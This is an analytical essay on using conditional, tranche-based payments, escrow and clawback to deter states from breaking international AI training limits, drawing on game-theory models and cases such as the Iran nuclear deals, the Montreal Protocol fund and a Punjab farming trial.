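Compensation payments work least well against a government that expects breaking the limits to give it a permanent win in the AI race. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Cooperation is stable if U(1 − p)w < 1, where U is the value of winning, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first country to cheat goes on to win. If U is 1.5 and p is 10%, a country will cheat only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74%. If U is 2 and p is still 10%, that threshold falls to 56%.

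Adding a payment worth s that ends with the violation changes the right-hand side to 1 + s. If U is 2, p is 10% and the country thinks it has a 74% chance of winning, the payment would have to be worth at least 0.33, a third of everything the country values about the cooperative outcome, including its security and independence. The $12 billion a year in the worked example is 0.06% of output for a country that produces $20 trillion a year. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer the leader concessions to make cooperation more attractive. Concessions over security or territory might be large enough, but I doubt cash would be.

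The problem gets worse if governments value power and resources in proportion to how much they get. In that case, Aarne and Petrie put U between 2 and 10.

A successful breakout would also make the penalty irrelevant. A country with an overwhelming economic and military lead would not need the next $3 billion, and the payer might be unable to withhold anything from it.

Fear of catastrophe might restrain such a country where money could not, but researchers disagree. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hit both sides. In this model, a country that holds back does not escape the catastrophe if its rival goes ahead, so the size of the disaster does not affect when either country deploys, and both rush. In a preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues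 (2026) find instead that pausing serves each state's own interest once it regards losing control of AI as bad enough. They disagree largely because Tan assumes that the race is already under way, while Roussel and colleagues let both states choose between racing and pausing.

Roussel and colleagues also describe situations in which payment would have very different effects. If both states would prefer a joint pause but each fears that the other will cheat, better monitoring would help more than compensation. If the leader is willing to pause but the follower sees a chance to overtake it, the follower is the right country to offer a conditional payment. If both states fear defeat more than catastrophe, the payment would have to be large enough to outweigh their fear of defeat, and few payers could afford that.

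Tan proposes making winning less valuable by having the winner share its prize. An advantage over a fixed payment is that the amount at stake grows with the value of the technology. Tan argues that sharing could also stabilize an agreement in the final stage, when verification alone becomes unstable. However, the winner might be powerful enough to break its promise to share, whereas a fixed payment is made before anyone has won.

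Governments may also be wrong about how decisive a breakout would be. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The breakout benefits the follower only if it can use a temporary lead. A payer might therefore achieve more by convincing the recipient that a breakout would fail than by offering another $10 billion.

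### Impatient governments and disobedient companies

Few governments value a dollar due in five years as much as a dollar due tomorrow, but the basic condition treats the two as equal. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) studies repeated games in which one violation ends cooperation for good. That threat deters violations only if each player gives enough weight to future rounds, and a player may not know how much weight the other gives them.

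If a government values money due in a year at two-thirds of money paid now, the $60 billion schedule would be worth about $24 billion to it at the start. With q at 0.5, the payments would then deter violations worth up to $12 billion to the government, instead of $30 billion. A leader who expected to leave office in two years, and cared about nothing after that, would count only the first eight tranches, which also total $24 billion.

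Impatience can discourage cheating when the gains from a secret programme take years to arrive. A government that cares only about the next six months has little use for a breakout that takes 12 months. The risk of cheating is greatest when the gain comes early and the certifier finds the violation late. Gan notes that discounting increases the monitoring needed, because a late finding then costs the violator less.

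Tan cites Growiec and Prettner, who find that people become more impatient as the risk of extinction rises, and invest less in reducing it. If governments behave similarly, those most worried about AI may put the least value on payments several years away.

Companies pose a different problem because they do not receive V. A company that could earn $5 billion from a forbidden model would compare that sum with the penalties it would face at home, and the international payment would affect it only through its government. Gan's game does not model companies and governments together, but an agreement would have to account for both. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to have assurance that neither they "nor anyone else" is advancing AI capabilities. Under Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results.

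Conditional payment gives the government a reason to regulate companies well. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some company will break the limit and a 50% chance that inspectors will find out if it does. With $60 billion in payments at stake, the government's expected loss is $3 billion, and it should be willing to spend up to that much to prevent the violation.

But the same payment gives the government a reason to hide a violation that it discovers before anyone else does. If reporting the company would cost the government the whole $60 billion, it does better to keep quiet and accept a 50% chance of being caught. It would report the violation if doing so cost less than $30 billion, the average loss from hiding it. Negotiators could therefore set a much smaller penalty for violations that the government reports and stops. They would also need to require the government to destroy the forbidden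 model. Otherwise, it could let a company finish training, report the violation and keep the benefit.

The contract also has to specify whose violations count. In the worked example, the certifier looks for training runs under the recipient's control, and a government could argue that a private company's secret run was outside its control. Counting every run on the recipient's territory would include such runs, but it would also hold the government responsible for companies that deceived it.

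### Small violations and better monitoring

Payments may still be useful even if they fail to deter a decisive breakout, because many violations would be much smaller. An operator might leave some chips off the register, or a company might exceed the ceiling to improve a commercial product. If such a violation were worth $2 billion, the threat of losing the full $60 billion would deter it even if q were only 3.4%.

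However, smaller violations are harder to detect, so q falls along with G. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters, which makes hidden computing power harder to find.

A violation can also use a small share of the world's chips and still matter greatly. A comment on *additional research for plan a* quotes an AI Futures Project estimate that China, if it started a year before an agreement, could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The comment puts the middle estimate at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At half speed, that many chips would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 22 minutes and 10^27 FLOP in about 15 days. The estimate does not allow for later detection, and AI Futures Project says it remains very uncertain about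 covert projects. But a government with such a stockpile would be weighing a strategic gain, and the prospect of losing $60 billion would be unlikely to stop it.

Some of the money might be better spent on raising q. In the worked example, raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the largest gain that the payments deter from $30 billion to $36 billion. The payer would have to add $12 billion to the payments for the same effect. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial verification hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions. If the hardware raised q by even ten percentage points, it would cost less than the equivalent increase in payments.

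Koopmanschap and Barten suggest whistleblower programmes as another way to expose hidden data centres. A $100 million reward would be life-changing for an engineer and cost the fund one-thirtieth of a tranche.

Gan's game allows a rough comparison between paying the follower and paying for monitoring. At month 24, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost each country 1.8, but neither will pay more than 1.5. An outside fund could cover the missing 0.3 for each country, or 0.6 in total. Alternatively, it could reduce the monitoring needed by making a conditional payment of about 0.36 to the follower. The payment is cheaper, but it works only if the leader can be deterred as easily as before. Paying for monitoring would help deter both countries.

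A fund could also pay for safety research. Gan finds that if both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation can last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9, because the pause leaves both of them safer. Paying cash makes the agreement less valuable to the leader, but spending the money on making the follower's AI safer would bring the leader some benefit in return.

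## Paying in tranches

The worked example uses an even schedule, dividing $60 billion into 20 equal quarterly tranches. A front-loaded schedule pays more of the money early, and a back-loaded schedule pays more of it late. All three can cost the payer the same $60 billion, but the schedule determines how much remains unpaid on any given day, and therefore how large a violation the threat of losing that money can deter.

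The table compares the even schedule with two alternatives. In the front-loaded one, the payer pays $12 billion at signing and then 20 quarterly tranches of $2.4 billion. In the back-loaded one, it pays the same 20 tranches but withholds the $12 billion until the end of the fifth year. Each cell shows the unpaid money and, in brackets, the largest gain from a violation that it deters if the certifier has a 50% chance of detecting the violation in time.

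| At the start of | Front-loaded | Even | Back-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first quarter | $48bn ($24bn) | $60bn ($30bn) | $60bn ($30bn) |
| The third year | $28.8bn ($14.4bn) | $36bn ($18bn) | $40.8bn ($20.4bn) |
| The fifth year | $9.6bn ($4.8bn) | $12bn ($6bn) | $21.6bn ($10.8bn) |
| The last quarter | $2.4bn ($1.2bn) | $3bn ($1.5bn) | $14.4bn ($7.2bn) |

The back-loaded schedule deters violations as much as the even one on the first day and almost five times as much in the last quarter. If deterrence were the only concern, the payer should hold back as much as it can. But the recipient would then have to comply for five years in return for a promise it may not believe.

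### Dividing a bargain into small steps

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between adversaries, gave a classic reason for splitting a payment. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined two parties who each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. If one gives first, the other may back out, so perhaps neither gives anything. If they make a series of small donations instead, each can test the other's good faith while risking little money. Each also has a reason to keep giving, because a refusal would end the exchange.

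Quarterly tranches do the same for a training limit. A recipient that loses $10 billion a year by complying risks only $2.5 billion before it learns whether the payer will pay. If the first tranche never comes, it can leave. Monthly tranches would reduce that risk to about $0.8 billion. However, if inspectors reported only once a quarter, two of every three monthly payments would go out without new evidence. (Very frequent or continuous payment may have another use, against recipients that threaten to resume training.)

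Schelling's argument is difficult to apply here because money can be divided much more finely than security. The payer can limit its financial loss to one tranche, but the recipient can do most of the damage in a single step, since a large data centre could pass MIRI's ceiling within days. Small tranches therefore protect the payer's budget much better than they protect the payer from a dangerous AI model.

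Small steps also work only while more steps are to come. At the end of the twentieth and last quarter, the payer has already received all the compliance it was paying for and could keep the final $3 billion. A recipient that expects this has no reason to comply in that quarter. The payer then has less reason to pay for the nineteenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. But governments seldom think that far ahead, and a payer that wants other states to sign similar agreements has a reputation to protect. Escrow could also take the decision away from the payer. A recipient that is certain the payer will pay may still be tempted to cheat in the last quarter.

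### The last quarter

When one tranche of $3 billion remains and q is 0.5, a recipient that cheats expects to lose $1.5 billion. The state that loses $10 billion a year by complying would save $2.5 billion by ignoring the limit for that quarter, plus anything it gained from the new model, so it would do better to cheat. With the final payment of $12 billion, its expected loss would rise to $7.2 billion, and the saving alone would no longer make cheating worthwhile.

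Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a similar scheme for police officers and other officials who might take bribes in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). Officials would earn more than they could elsewhere, so dismissal would cost them money. The premium has to be larger if bribes are larger or detection is less likely. An official close to retirement has few years of premium left to lose, so Becker and Stigler added a pension that a dishonest official would forfeit. New officials would pay an entrance fee, in effect a deposit, to keep the premium and pension from making the job too generous.

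Their reasoning gives a minimum size for the final payment, because the basic condition requires at least G/q to be unpaid in the last quarter. If the recipient could gain $20 billion by cheating then, and q is 0.5, the payer must still owe $40 billion. A total of $60 billion would then be split into quarterly tranches of only about $1.05 billion and a final payment of about $39 billion. The recipient would lose $2.5 billion a quarter, more than each tranche, and would be $29 billion out of pocket just before the final payment. Few governments would accept that, and any that did would have good reason to worry that the final payment might not arrive.

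Impatience makes the problem worse. The impatient government that valued the even schedule at about $24 billion on the first day would value the back-loaded one at about $21 billion. For this government, back-loading slightly weakens deterrence at the start to strengthen it at the end. To make the two schedules equally attractive at signing, the payer would have to raise the final payment from $12 billion to about $37 billion.

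The comparison with a pension also fails because a retired police officer can no longer sell favours, while a state that has collected its final $12 billion still has its chips and researchers. If the training limit is meant to outlast the payments, paying in tranches only postpones the moment when the payer has nothing left to withhold. The last payment should therefore fall due when the limit ends, or when the recipient has given up the equipment it would need for a violation. Otherwise the parties need a new payment schedule or a sanction ready for the day after the last payment.

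### Agreements with no end date

That is a serious problem for the MIRI proposal, because Scher and colleagues want a halt that lasts until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades. Twenty tranches would cover only the beginning of the halt. Paying $12 billion a year for 30 years would cost $360 billion.

*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) studies how the timing of rewards should change in agreements that could go on forever. It models a principal who pays an agent to do something costly. The principal must honour its agreement for the current period but can refuse to make another. The agent can take the current payment and shirk. An agreement is self-enforcing if, at every date, the agent expects to do at least as well by continuing as by shirking, and the principal at least as well by continuing as by leaving.

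Suppose the principal still expects to profit from the relationship in later years. It could pay the agent a little less today and make up the difference later. The agent would be no worse off overall, but it would have more to lose by shirking, so the principal could ask it to do more today. Both could share the benefit. They could keep improving the agreement in this way until the principal had promised the agent all its future profit.

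Ray proves that every efficient self-enforcing agreement reaches the terms best for the agent after a finite number of periods. If a dollar is always worth the same to both sides, those terms then stay constant. In Ray's employment example, the worker at first earns only enough to make up for the effort and has to work harder each period. Later the wage rises permanently, whereas the worked example pays the reward as a lump sum.

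How long the agent waits for better terms depends on its bargaining power. An agent strong enough to claim all the gains gets the best terms immediately. A small state might accept bare compensation for several years in return for more later, but China or the United States would probably refuse.

A few of Ray's assumptions fit a training limit badly. In the model, each side sees everything the other has done, but a certifier may miss a hidden data centre. The result also disappears if the two sides bargain afresh every period with the same relative strength, as governments may well do. And once the agent's terms have improved, the principal might want to replace that agent with a cheaper one. Ray answers that other agents may see this and punish the principal, or that a replacement may be costly to find. This risk is small here because a payer can hardly replace a country that has a million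 AI chips. The greater risk is that the payer stops paying altogether, which would breach the one obligation Ray's principal always keeps.

An open-ended schedule avoids having a final quarter that is known in advance. Suppose the payer owes $3 billion a quarter for as long as the pause lasts, and each quarter has a 5% chance of being the last. However long the pause has already lasted, the recipient can expect another 20 tranches on average. Ignoring interest, V stays at $60 billion, which is enough to deter violations that would gain the recipient up to $30 billion.

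But the recipient will revise that 5%. If the agreement is visibly failing and the chance of its ending rises to 50% a quarter, the recipient can expect only two more tranches, and the payments will deter a breakout only if it would gain the recipient no more than $3 billion. A head start would also be most valuable then, because other states would be about to resume training. In Gan's model, a breakout becomes more tempting as the pause goes on, so even a stable payment would eventually be too small.

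A rolling schedule might be easier to finance than an open-ended promise. The payer would begin with 20 tranches and add four more at the end of each year in which the recipient complied. At least 16 tranches, or $48 billion, would always remain unpaid. The annual extension would need to be automatic, because otherwise either government could use it to renegotiate the price.

### When the recipient doubts the payer

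All these calculations assume that the recipient believes it will be paid. If the recipient thinks the payer will honour its debts with probability r, the condition for deterrence becomes qrV ≥ G. When r is 0.5, the $60 billion deters gains of up to $15 billion instead of $30 billion.

Doubt about whether payments will be made reduces the value of late payments most. If there is a 10% chance each year that a new government will repudiate the agreement, a payment due after five years has a 59% chance of arriving. The final $12 billion would then be worth about $7 billion to the recipient, before discounting for the delay.

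Paying some in advance might reduce this doubt, but it leaves the payer with less to withhold. Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues (2022), in *Money (Not) to Burn*, tested this trade-off with farmers in Punjab, India, who burn the stalks left after the rice harvest to clear their fields for wheat. The smoke is a major cause of air pollution in northern India. Burning is illegal, but the authorities rarely enforce the ban.

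The trial covered 1,668 farmers in 171 villages during the 2019 season. The researchers assigned whole villages at random to one of three groups:

- In 51 villages, farmers received no offer.
- In 58 villages, they could sign a standard contract that paid 800 or 1,600 rupees an acre after an inspector confirmed that they had burned nothing.
- In 62 villages, they could sign a contract worth 800 rupees an acre in total, with a quarter or a half of it paid within days of signing. They kept this advance even if they went on to burn their fields.

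Farmers who signed had to call an inspector after clearing their fields and before sowing wheat, when signs of burning are easiest to see. A farmer who burned any plot lost the whole conditional payment.

In both groups offered a contract, about 72% of farmers signed, but only 8.5% of those offered the standard contract complied. Among those offered part of the money in advance, 18% complied, although they had less to gain by doing so. Compliance was higher under both versions of the advance contract than under the standard contract that paid twice as much, but the sample was too small to compare individual versions reliably.

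Those figures count only farmers who called for an inspection, so the advance might have persuaded more farmers to call without reducing burning. To check, Jack and colleagues used satellite images to estimate burning in all three groups. The share of farmers who burned nothing was about 8 percentage points higher with the advance than with no offer. The standard contract had no detectable effect, which suggests it paid farmers who would have left their fields unburned anyway. The satellite method classified plots correctly 82% of the time and separated the two contracts less clearly than the inspections did (p = 0.07).

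The advance did not waste money, even though many farmers took it and still burned their fields. Contracts with the advance paid about $51 for each acre saved from burning, compared with $64 under the standard contract, though the $64 estimate is very uncertain.

It is less clear why the advance worked. Farmers may have distrusted the promise of later payment, since only 13% entirely trusted the government and 7% trusted non-governmental organisations, or they may have needed cash to rent equipment. At the end of the trial, farmers offered the advance were 7 percentage points more likely to say they had trusted the later payment, while cash shortages mattered about equally in both groups, which points towards trust as the explanation. But that explanation predicts that the advance would work better for the farmers who were most distrustful at the start, and it did not work noticeably better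 for them.

Wealthy states do not need an advance to afford compliance, so only the argument about trust applies to them. The trial also shows that an advance does little if the total payment is too small. Renting a baler, the cheaper of the alternatives to burning, cost about 1,000 rupees an acre, but the payment on offer was only 800. Most farmers burned their fields under either contract.

Suppose the payer in the worked example advances a quarter of the $60 billion, as in one of the Punjab contracts, leaving $45 billion to withhold. Without the advance, r is 50% and the full sum deters gains of up to $15 billion. If the advance raises r to 80%, the remaining money deters gains of up to $18 billion, but if r rises only to 60%, the limit drops to $13.5 billion. The advance strengthens deterrence only if it raises r above two-thirds.

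Jack and colleagues suggest that a smaller advance might be enough if distrust is the main obstacle, and that the need for one could fade as trust grows. A payer could therefore combine a small advance with a large final payment: $6 billion at signing, 20 tranches of $2.1 billion and $12 billion at the end. In the last quarter, this would deter violations that would gain the recipient up to $7 billion, nearly as much as under the back-loaded schedule. The tranches would total $8 billion less than the recipient's losses over five years, but the advance would cover most of the gap.

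### Iran's instalments

Governments wrote such a schedule into the interim nuclear deal that Iran signed in November 2013 with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to freeze or reverse the most sensitive parts of its nuclear programme while negotiations continued. Among other things, it would stop enriching uranium to nearly 20%, which is much closer to weapons grade than the fuel in most power reactors. In return, the six powers would ease some sanctions and let Iran withdraw $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue, which sanctions had frozen in foreign banks.

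The American government's timetable, reproduced in USIP's *White House* (2014), had eight instalments over six months. Six were for $550 million each, and Iran would get them if the IAEA confirmed that Iran was keeping its commitments. The other two, for $450 million each, depended on Iran diluting half of its near-20% uranium gas to a lower enrichment. Iran would get one when the IAEA confirmed that the dilution was halfway done and the other when it confirmed that the dilution was finished. The last $550 million was due on day 180, if Iran had fulfilled all its commitments.

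The schedule favoured the payers, because Iran had to stop enriching to nearly 20% on 20 January 2014 and the first money was not due until 1 February. The two dilution payments also depended on something inspectors can measure, which is how much uranium a country has diluted. Most of Iran's other commitments were promises to refrain from something, which are harder to confirm. An AI agreement could copy the dilution payments by attaching special tranches to tasks such as moving chips into monitored data centres. After the first year or so, though, the recipient would mostly be refraining from training.

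Iran carried out its commitments, and the six powers released all eight instalments. But released payments do not always arrive on time. The Arms Control Association noted reports of trouble transferring parts of the first five to Iranian banks. The last was due on 20 July, and Iran Watch (2014) relayed an Iranian news agency's report on 9 August that it had arrived from India through the central bank of the United Arab Emirates. A contract should therefore set a date for the money to reach the recipient, as well as a date for the payer to authorise it.

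When the six months ran out without a permanent agreement, the parties extended the deal by four months. According to the American statement in Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014), Iran would get another $2.8 billion. Iran also agreed to turn some of its enriched uranium into reactor fuel, which would be harder to use in a weapon. The Arms Control Association records that the next extension released $700 million a month and gave inspectors more access to centrifuge factories. The rate was $700 million a month in all three stages, although Iran had two chances to demand more and its obligations grew.

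Iran's main reward for complying was the prospect of a permanent agreement, rather than the $700 million a month. The same American statement estimated that oil sanctions would cost Iran $15 billion during the four-month extension, more than five times what it would receive. About $100 billion of its foreign reserves remained mostly inaccessible. Washington had an interest in making the relief look small, but the difference is so large that some exaggeration would not change the conclusion. Although the eight instalments were similar, the schedule as a whole was therefore heavily back-loaded.

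Iran received that reward on 16 January 2016. The IAEA certified that Iran had completed the required tasks, and the United States, the UN and the European Union stopped applying specified sanctions the same day (Congressional Research Service, *Iran Nuclear Agreement*, 2016). Two years later, President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions. Any government asked to limit AI training now and collect most of its compensation later can cite this history.

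American negotiators used a heavily back-loaded offer again in 2026. In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end a war that began in February and negotiate over Iran's nuclear programme for 60 days. Axios' *Breaking down the billions Iran could receive under Trump's deal* (2026) reported that Iran could sell oil during the talks. An investment fund of perhaps $300 billion would follow only if the two sides reached a final agreement. American officials called this "pay for performance", although they admitted that some benefits would come first.

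The two governments gave different accounts of when Iran would get its frozen money. Iranian state media said signing was enough, which American officials denied. According to a source who described the text to Axios, the money would become available "upon the implementation of this MOU", which could mean after the first step or after the last. Later that month, Bloomberg's *Iran Says $12 Billion to Be Unfrozen Ahead of Rubio's Gulf Tour* reported Iran's claim that it would receive two instalments of $6 billion, an amount Washington had not confirmed. In early July, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran announces end of technical talks in Qatar*, Iran announced an agreement to release the first $6 billion for buying goods. The 2014 timetable had left much less room for dispute because it set a date, an amount and a condition for every payment.

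### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out ozone-damaging chemicals, has a longer record of paying in tranches. Its Multilateral Fund covers developing countries' extra costs of giving up these chemicals. Under the Fund's multi-year agreements, a country accepts a yearly limit on its consumption of the chemicals and receives a schedule of tranches. An executive committee, with equal numbers of seats for developed and developing countries, decides whether to release each tranche.

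Before it does so, the country normally has to show that it has met its consumption limits so far and provide independent verification of the figures. It must also report good progress on the work that earlier tranches paid for, and submit a plan for the next stage. (A separate penalty applies if it consumes too much.)

Each tranche is released because of past compliance but pays for future work. This suits factories, which have to buy new equipment before they can stop using the old chemicals. A state that had to compensate data-centre owners might want the same arrangement for AI. The payer would release the first $3 billion at signing, and each later tranche at the start of a quarter if the certifier had confirmed compliance in the previous one. Because the recipient would be paid in advance, it would have all $60 billion by the start of the last quarter. The payer would need to hold back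 a final payment to have any influence over compliance in that quarter.

Cheating as payments run out is a smaller risk for the Multilateral Fund than it would be for an AI fund. Once a factory has replaced its equipment and its customers have switched to substitutes, its owners have little reason to go back, so the temptation to cheat tends to shrink as the payments end. Under an AI training limit, chips and algorithms may keep improving, so the temptation could be greatest when the last tranche is due.

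## Escrow, deposits and clawback

Either side can still break the agreement after the payment schedule is set. Escrow protects the recipient if the payer withholds a $3 billion tranche after the certifier has found compliance. Deposits and clawback protect the payer if the recipient collects most of the $60 billion and then trains a forbidden model.

| | Whose money is it? | Who holds it? | Whose default does it guard against? |
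|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The payer's | A third party, until the certifier reports compliance | The payer's |
| Deposit | The recipient's | A third party, until the agreement ends | The recipient's |
| Clawback | The recipient's, once the payer has paid it | The recipient | The recipient's |

One bank could hold both an escrow and a deposit. In the worked example, it might hold the payer's next $3 billion tranche in escrow and a $10 billion deposit from the recipient. The bank would pay the tranche to the recipient after a clean report. If a violation were confirmed, it would return the tranche to the payer, and the recipient would lose its deposit.

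### When the payer defaults

Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear agreement when it lost most of the sanctions relief it had received in return. The IAEA had been reporting for more than two years that Iran was carrying out its commitments when President Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, confirmed it again the next day. Trump objected to the agreement's terms, so no inspection result could have satisfied him. He said that some of the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

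The renewed American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran. European governments stayed in the agreement, but most large European companies left Iran to protect their American business. Iran kept to the main nuclear limits for about a year and then began to exceed them in steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an essay supporting AI Futures Project's proposal, says that the Iran agreement barely lasted two years, and concludes from this and other lapsed arms agreements that governments should get what they want from an AI deal within a decade or two. A recipient might instead conclude that it should ask the payer to put the money out of the payer's reach.

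Escrow would have protected only part of what Iran lost, because a bank can hold cash but not permission to sell oil or foreign companies' willingness to invest. Compensation under an AI agreement is therefore easier to secure if it is money rather than access to markets or chips.

Payers can also default by paying late. In 2010 Norway promised Indonesia up to $1 billion for reducing deforestation and the emissions it causes. The two governments later agreed that Indonesia had earned its first payment for results, about $56 million for avoiding about 11 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. The money had still not arrived in September 2021, when Indonesia ended the agreement, citing the missing payment. Norway said that talks on the legal terms of the transfer had been going well. The two governments signed a new agreement a year later, and Norway then paid.

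Norway and Indonesia both accepted that Indonesia had earned the money, so better measurement of the forests would not have helped. Escrow might have, because it would have required the two governments to agree on the account and the legal terms before the first result was due. The parties to an AI agreement could do this before the recipient switches off any chips.

Recipients have a further worry if the payer is also the leading AI power. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses agreements in which a leading country promises others a share of the benefits from its AI. A lagging country might fear that it could not enforce the promise, and that the leader would break it once the capability gap had made the leader far richer and stronger. A training limit that also binds the leader should slow the growth of that gap, but a leader that broke the limit might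 become strong enough to stop paying as well.

Escrow works for cash, which the leader can hand over now, but not for a share of profits that do not exist yet. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could deploy AI agents, programs that pursue goals on their own, that would refuse any instruction that breached a designated treaty. The article treats this as a proposal with technical and legal problems still to solve. In principle, an agent that managed the payer's accounts could refuse to divert the recipient's money, but the payer might replace it with one that would comply.

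### How much escrow adds

If the recipient sees only a 50% chance that the payer will honour its debts, the $60 billion deters violations worth up to $15 billion instead of $30 billion. Putting the whole sum in escrow would raise that limit back to $30 billion if the recipient trusted the bank completely.

Few payers would want to deposit $60 billion on the first day. Interest could cover most of the cost, but legislatures usually approve spending one year at a time. The payer could instead keep the next four tranches, or $12 billion, in escrow and top up the account as the bank paid them out. At the start, the recipient would count that $12 billion in full and the other $48 billion at half its value, so the payments would deter violations worth up to $18 billion. By the fifth year, the account would hold the entire $12 billion still owed, which would deter violations worth up to $6 billion,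 twice as much as without escrow.

Escrow has an advantage over the advance payments in the Punjab trial because the payer can earn the recipient's trust without waiving the compliance condition. The recipient can see that the money exists but still has to comply to receive it.

Iran and the United States used escrow in January 1981 to end the crisis in which Iran had held 52 Americans hostage for more than 14 months. The United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria, which had mediated, authorised the release of the money once it had certified that the hostages had left Iran. Much of the money repaid Iran's foreign bank loans, and Iran itself received just under $3 billion.

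That trigger was unusually easy to verify, since everybody could tell whether the aeroplane had taken off, and it happened only once. In the worked example, a certifier would have to report 20 times that something had not happened, and the bank would have to stay independent for five years.

A more recent arrangement failed within weeks. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, Iran released five Americans and the United States allowed about $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue to move from South Korea to accounts in Qatar. Iran could use the money only for food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. On 7 October, Hamas, an armed group that Iran supports, attacked Israel. Five days later, a senior US Treasury official told members of Congress that the United States and Qatar had agreed to keep the money from Iran for the time being, although American officials had said they had no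 evidence that Iran directed the attack.

Iran had carried out its side of the exchange, but Qatar had strong reasons to do as Washington asked. It hosts the largest American military base in the region, and its banks need access to dollars. A bank holding money in escrow therefore needs to be politically as well as legally independent of the payer. This is hard to arrange when the payer is the United States or China, because almost every large bank depends on at least one of them.

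The Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, which central banks own, is the obvious neutral candidate to hold the escrow. Governments created it in 1930 partly to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War, and its deposits have strong legal protection against seizure. But it suspended the Russian central bank's access to its services after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A Chinese government would probably ask whether it could lose access to its escrow account in a crisis over Taiwan.

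The parties could reduce this risk by dividing the money among banks in several countries and currencies. They should also agree which events, if any, could stop a payment even after the certifier has found compliance. If the payer can block the money because of a war or an election, the recipient will value the promised payment less, however carefully the inspectors work.

### Why clawback is difficult

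A court can usually make a company return money it owes, but a state is much harder to pursue. Sovereign immunity generally prevents one country's courts from trying another state or seizing its property. It has exceptions for commercial dealings, and a state can waive it in a contract, but embassies, warships and central bank reserves usually have extra protection.

Argentina waived its immunity when it issued the bonds it defaulted on in 2001, yet some creditors who won judgments in New York waited until 2016 for their money. In 2012 one of them persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval training ship, but an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release it. These creditors were trying to collect an undisputed debt, whereas a government accused of secretly training an AI model would probably deny owing anything.

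The recipient may also have spent the money, especially if it used each tranche to compensate data centre owners. A new government might not want to repay what its predecessor received. And if the violation produced a powerful new model, other states might hesitate to take the recipient's property by force.

Even a small chance of recovering past payments could improve deterrence late in the schedule. With a 50% chance of detection, the threat of losing the last tranche deters only violations worth up to $1.5 billion. If a detected violator also had a 10% chance of having to repay the $57 billion it had already received, that figure would rise to $4.35 billion. A clawback clause may therefore be worth including even if neither side expects it to work well. In return, the recipient would want protection from false findings, because it would have $60 billion at risk until the last day.

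### Deducting the debt from later payments

The easiest way to recover money from a state is to deduct it from later payments. If the recipient breaks the limit in the fifth quarter and the certifier finds out in the twelfth, the payer will have released seven tranches, or $21 billion, that it did not owe. It can deduct the whole amount from the nine remaining tranches, which are worth $27 billion. But if the certifier finds out in the eighteenth quarter, the payer will have overpaid by $39 billion and have only $9 billion left from which to deduct it.

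A deduction of this kind cannot exceed what the payer still owes. It therefore does not increase the largest penalty the recipient faces, and the recipient can always leave the agreement instead of accepting the deduction. Its main use is to deal with smaller violations without ending the agreement.

If a developing country consumes more ozone-damaging chemicals than its agreement with the Multilateral Fund allows, the Fund's executive committee can reduce its funding by a fixed amount for every excess kilogram, with more damaging chemicals counting for more. Some agreements set the reduction at $180 a kilogram and cap it at the size of the tranche the country is requesting. The committee never has to ask for money back, and a country that slightly misses its target knows roughly how much funding it will lose.

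An AI agreement could similarly deduct $1 billion for every 10^24 FLOP by which a training run exceeded the ceiling. Under MIRI's ceiling, a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would cost the recipient $1 billion, and a run of 4 × 10^24 would cost it an entire $3 billion tranche. If the parties copied the Fund's cap, a run of 10^26 FLOP would also cost only $3 billion, so a government that had already decided to break the limit would have no financial reason to stop at a small violation.

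Proportional penalties suit ozone agreements better than AI agreements because each extra kilogram of a chemical does about as much damage to the ozone layer as the last. Nobody knows how the danger of an AI model grows with the computation used to train it, and a single training run might do most of the harm. An AI agreement could make proportional deductions for accidents and small breaches, and require the recipient to forfeit everything it has at stake for larger violations.

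### Ecuador's refundable certificates

Ecuador tried to make a refund promise more credible by putting it in writing for contributors. In 2007 it offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil underground in Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon rainforest. In return, it asked the rest of the world for $3.6 billion, about half what it expected to earn from the oil. The United Nations Development Programme later set up a trust fund to receive the money. Contributors of larger sums could receive certificates, which earned no interest but entitled the holder to a refund if Ecuador ever allowed drilling.

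The fund was meant to invest the money in renewable energy in Ecuador, so a government that broke the promise would have had power stations rather than cash, though it would also have had new oil income. Contributors had reason to doubt they would be repaid, because Ecuador had defaulted on some of its foreign bonds in late 2008. By August 2013, when President Rafael Correa abandoned the plan, the fund had received only about $13 million. Ecuador began producing oil there in 2016. The fund held too little to test whether the country would have refunded billions.

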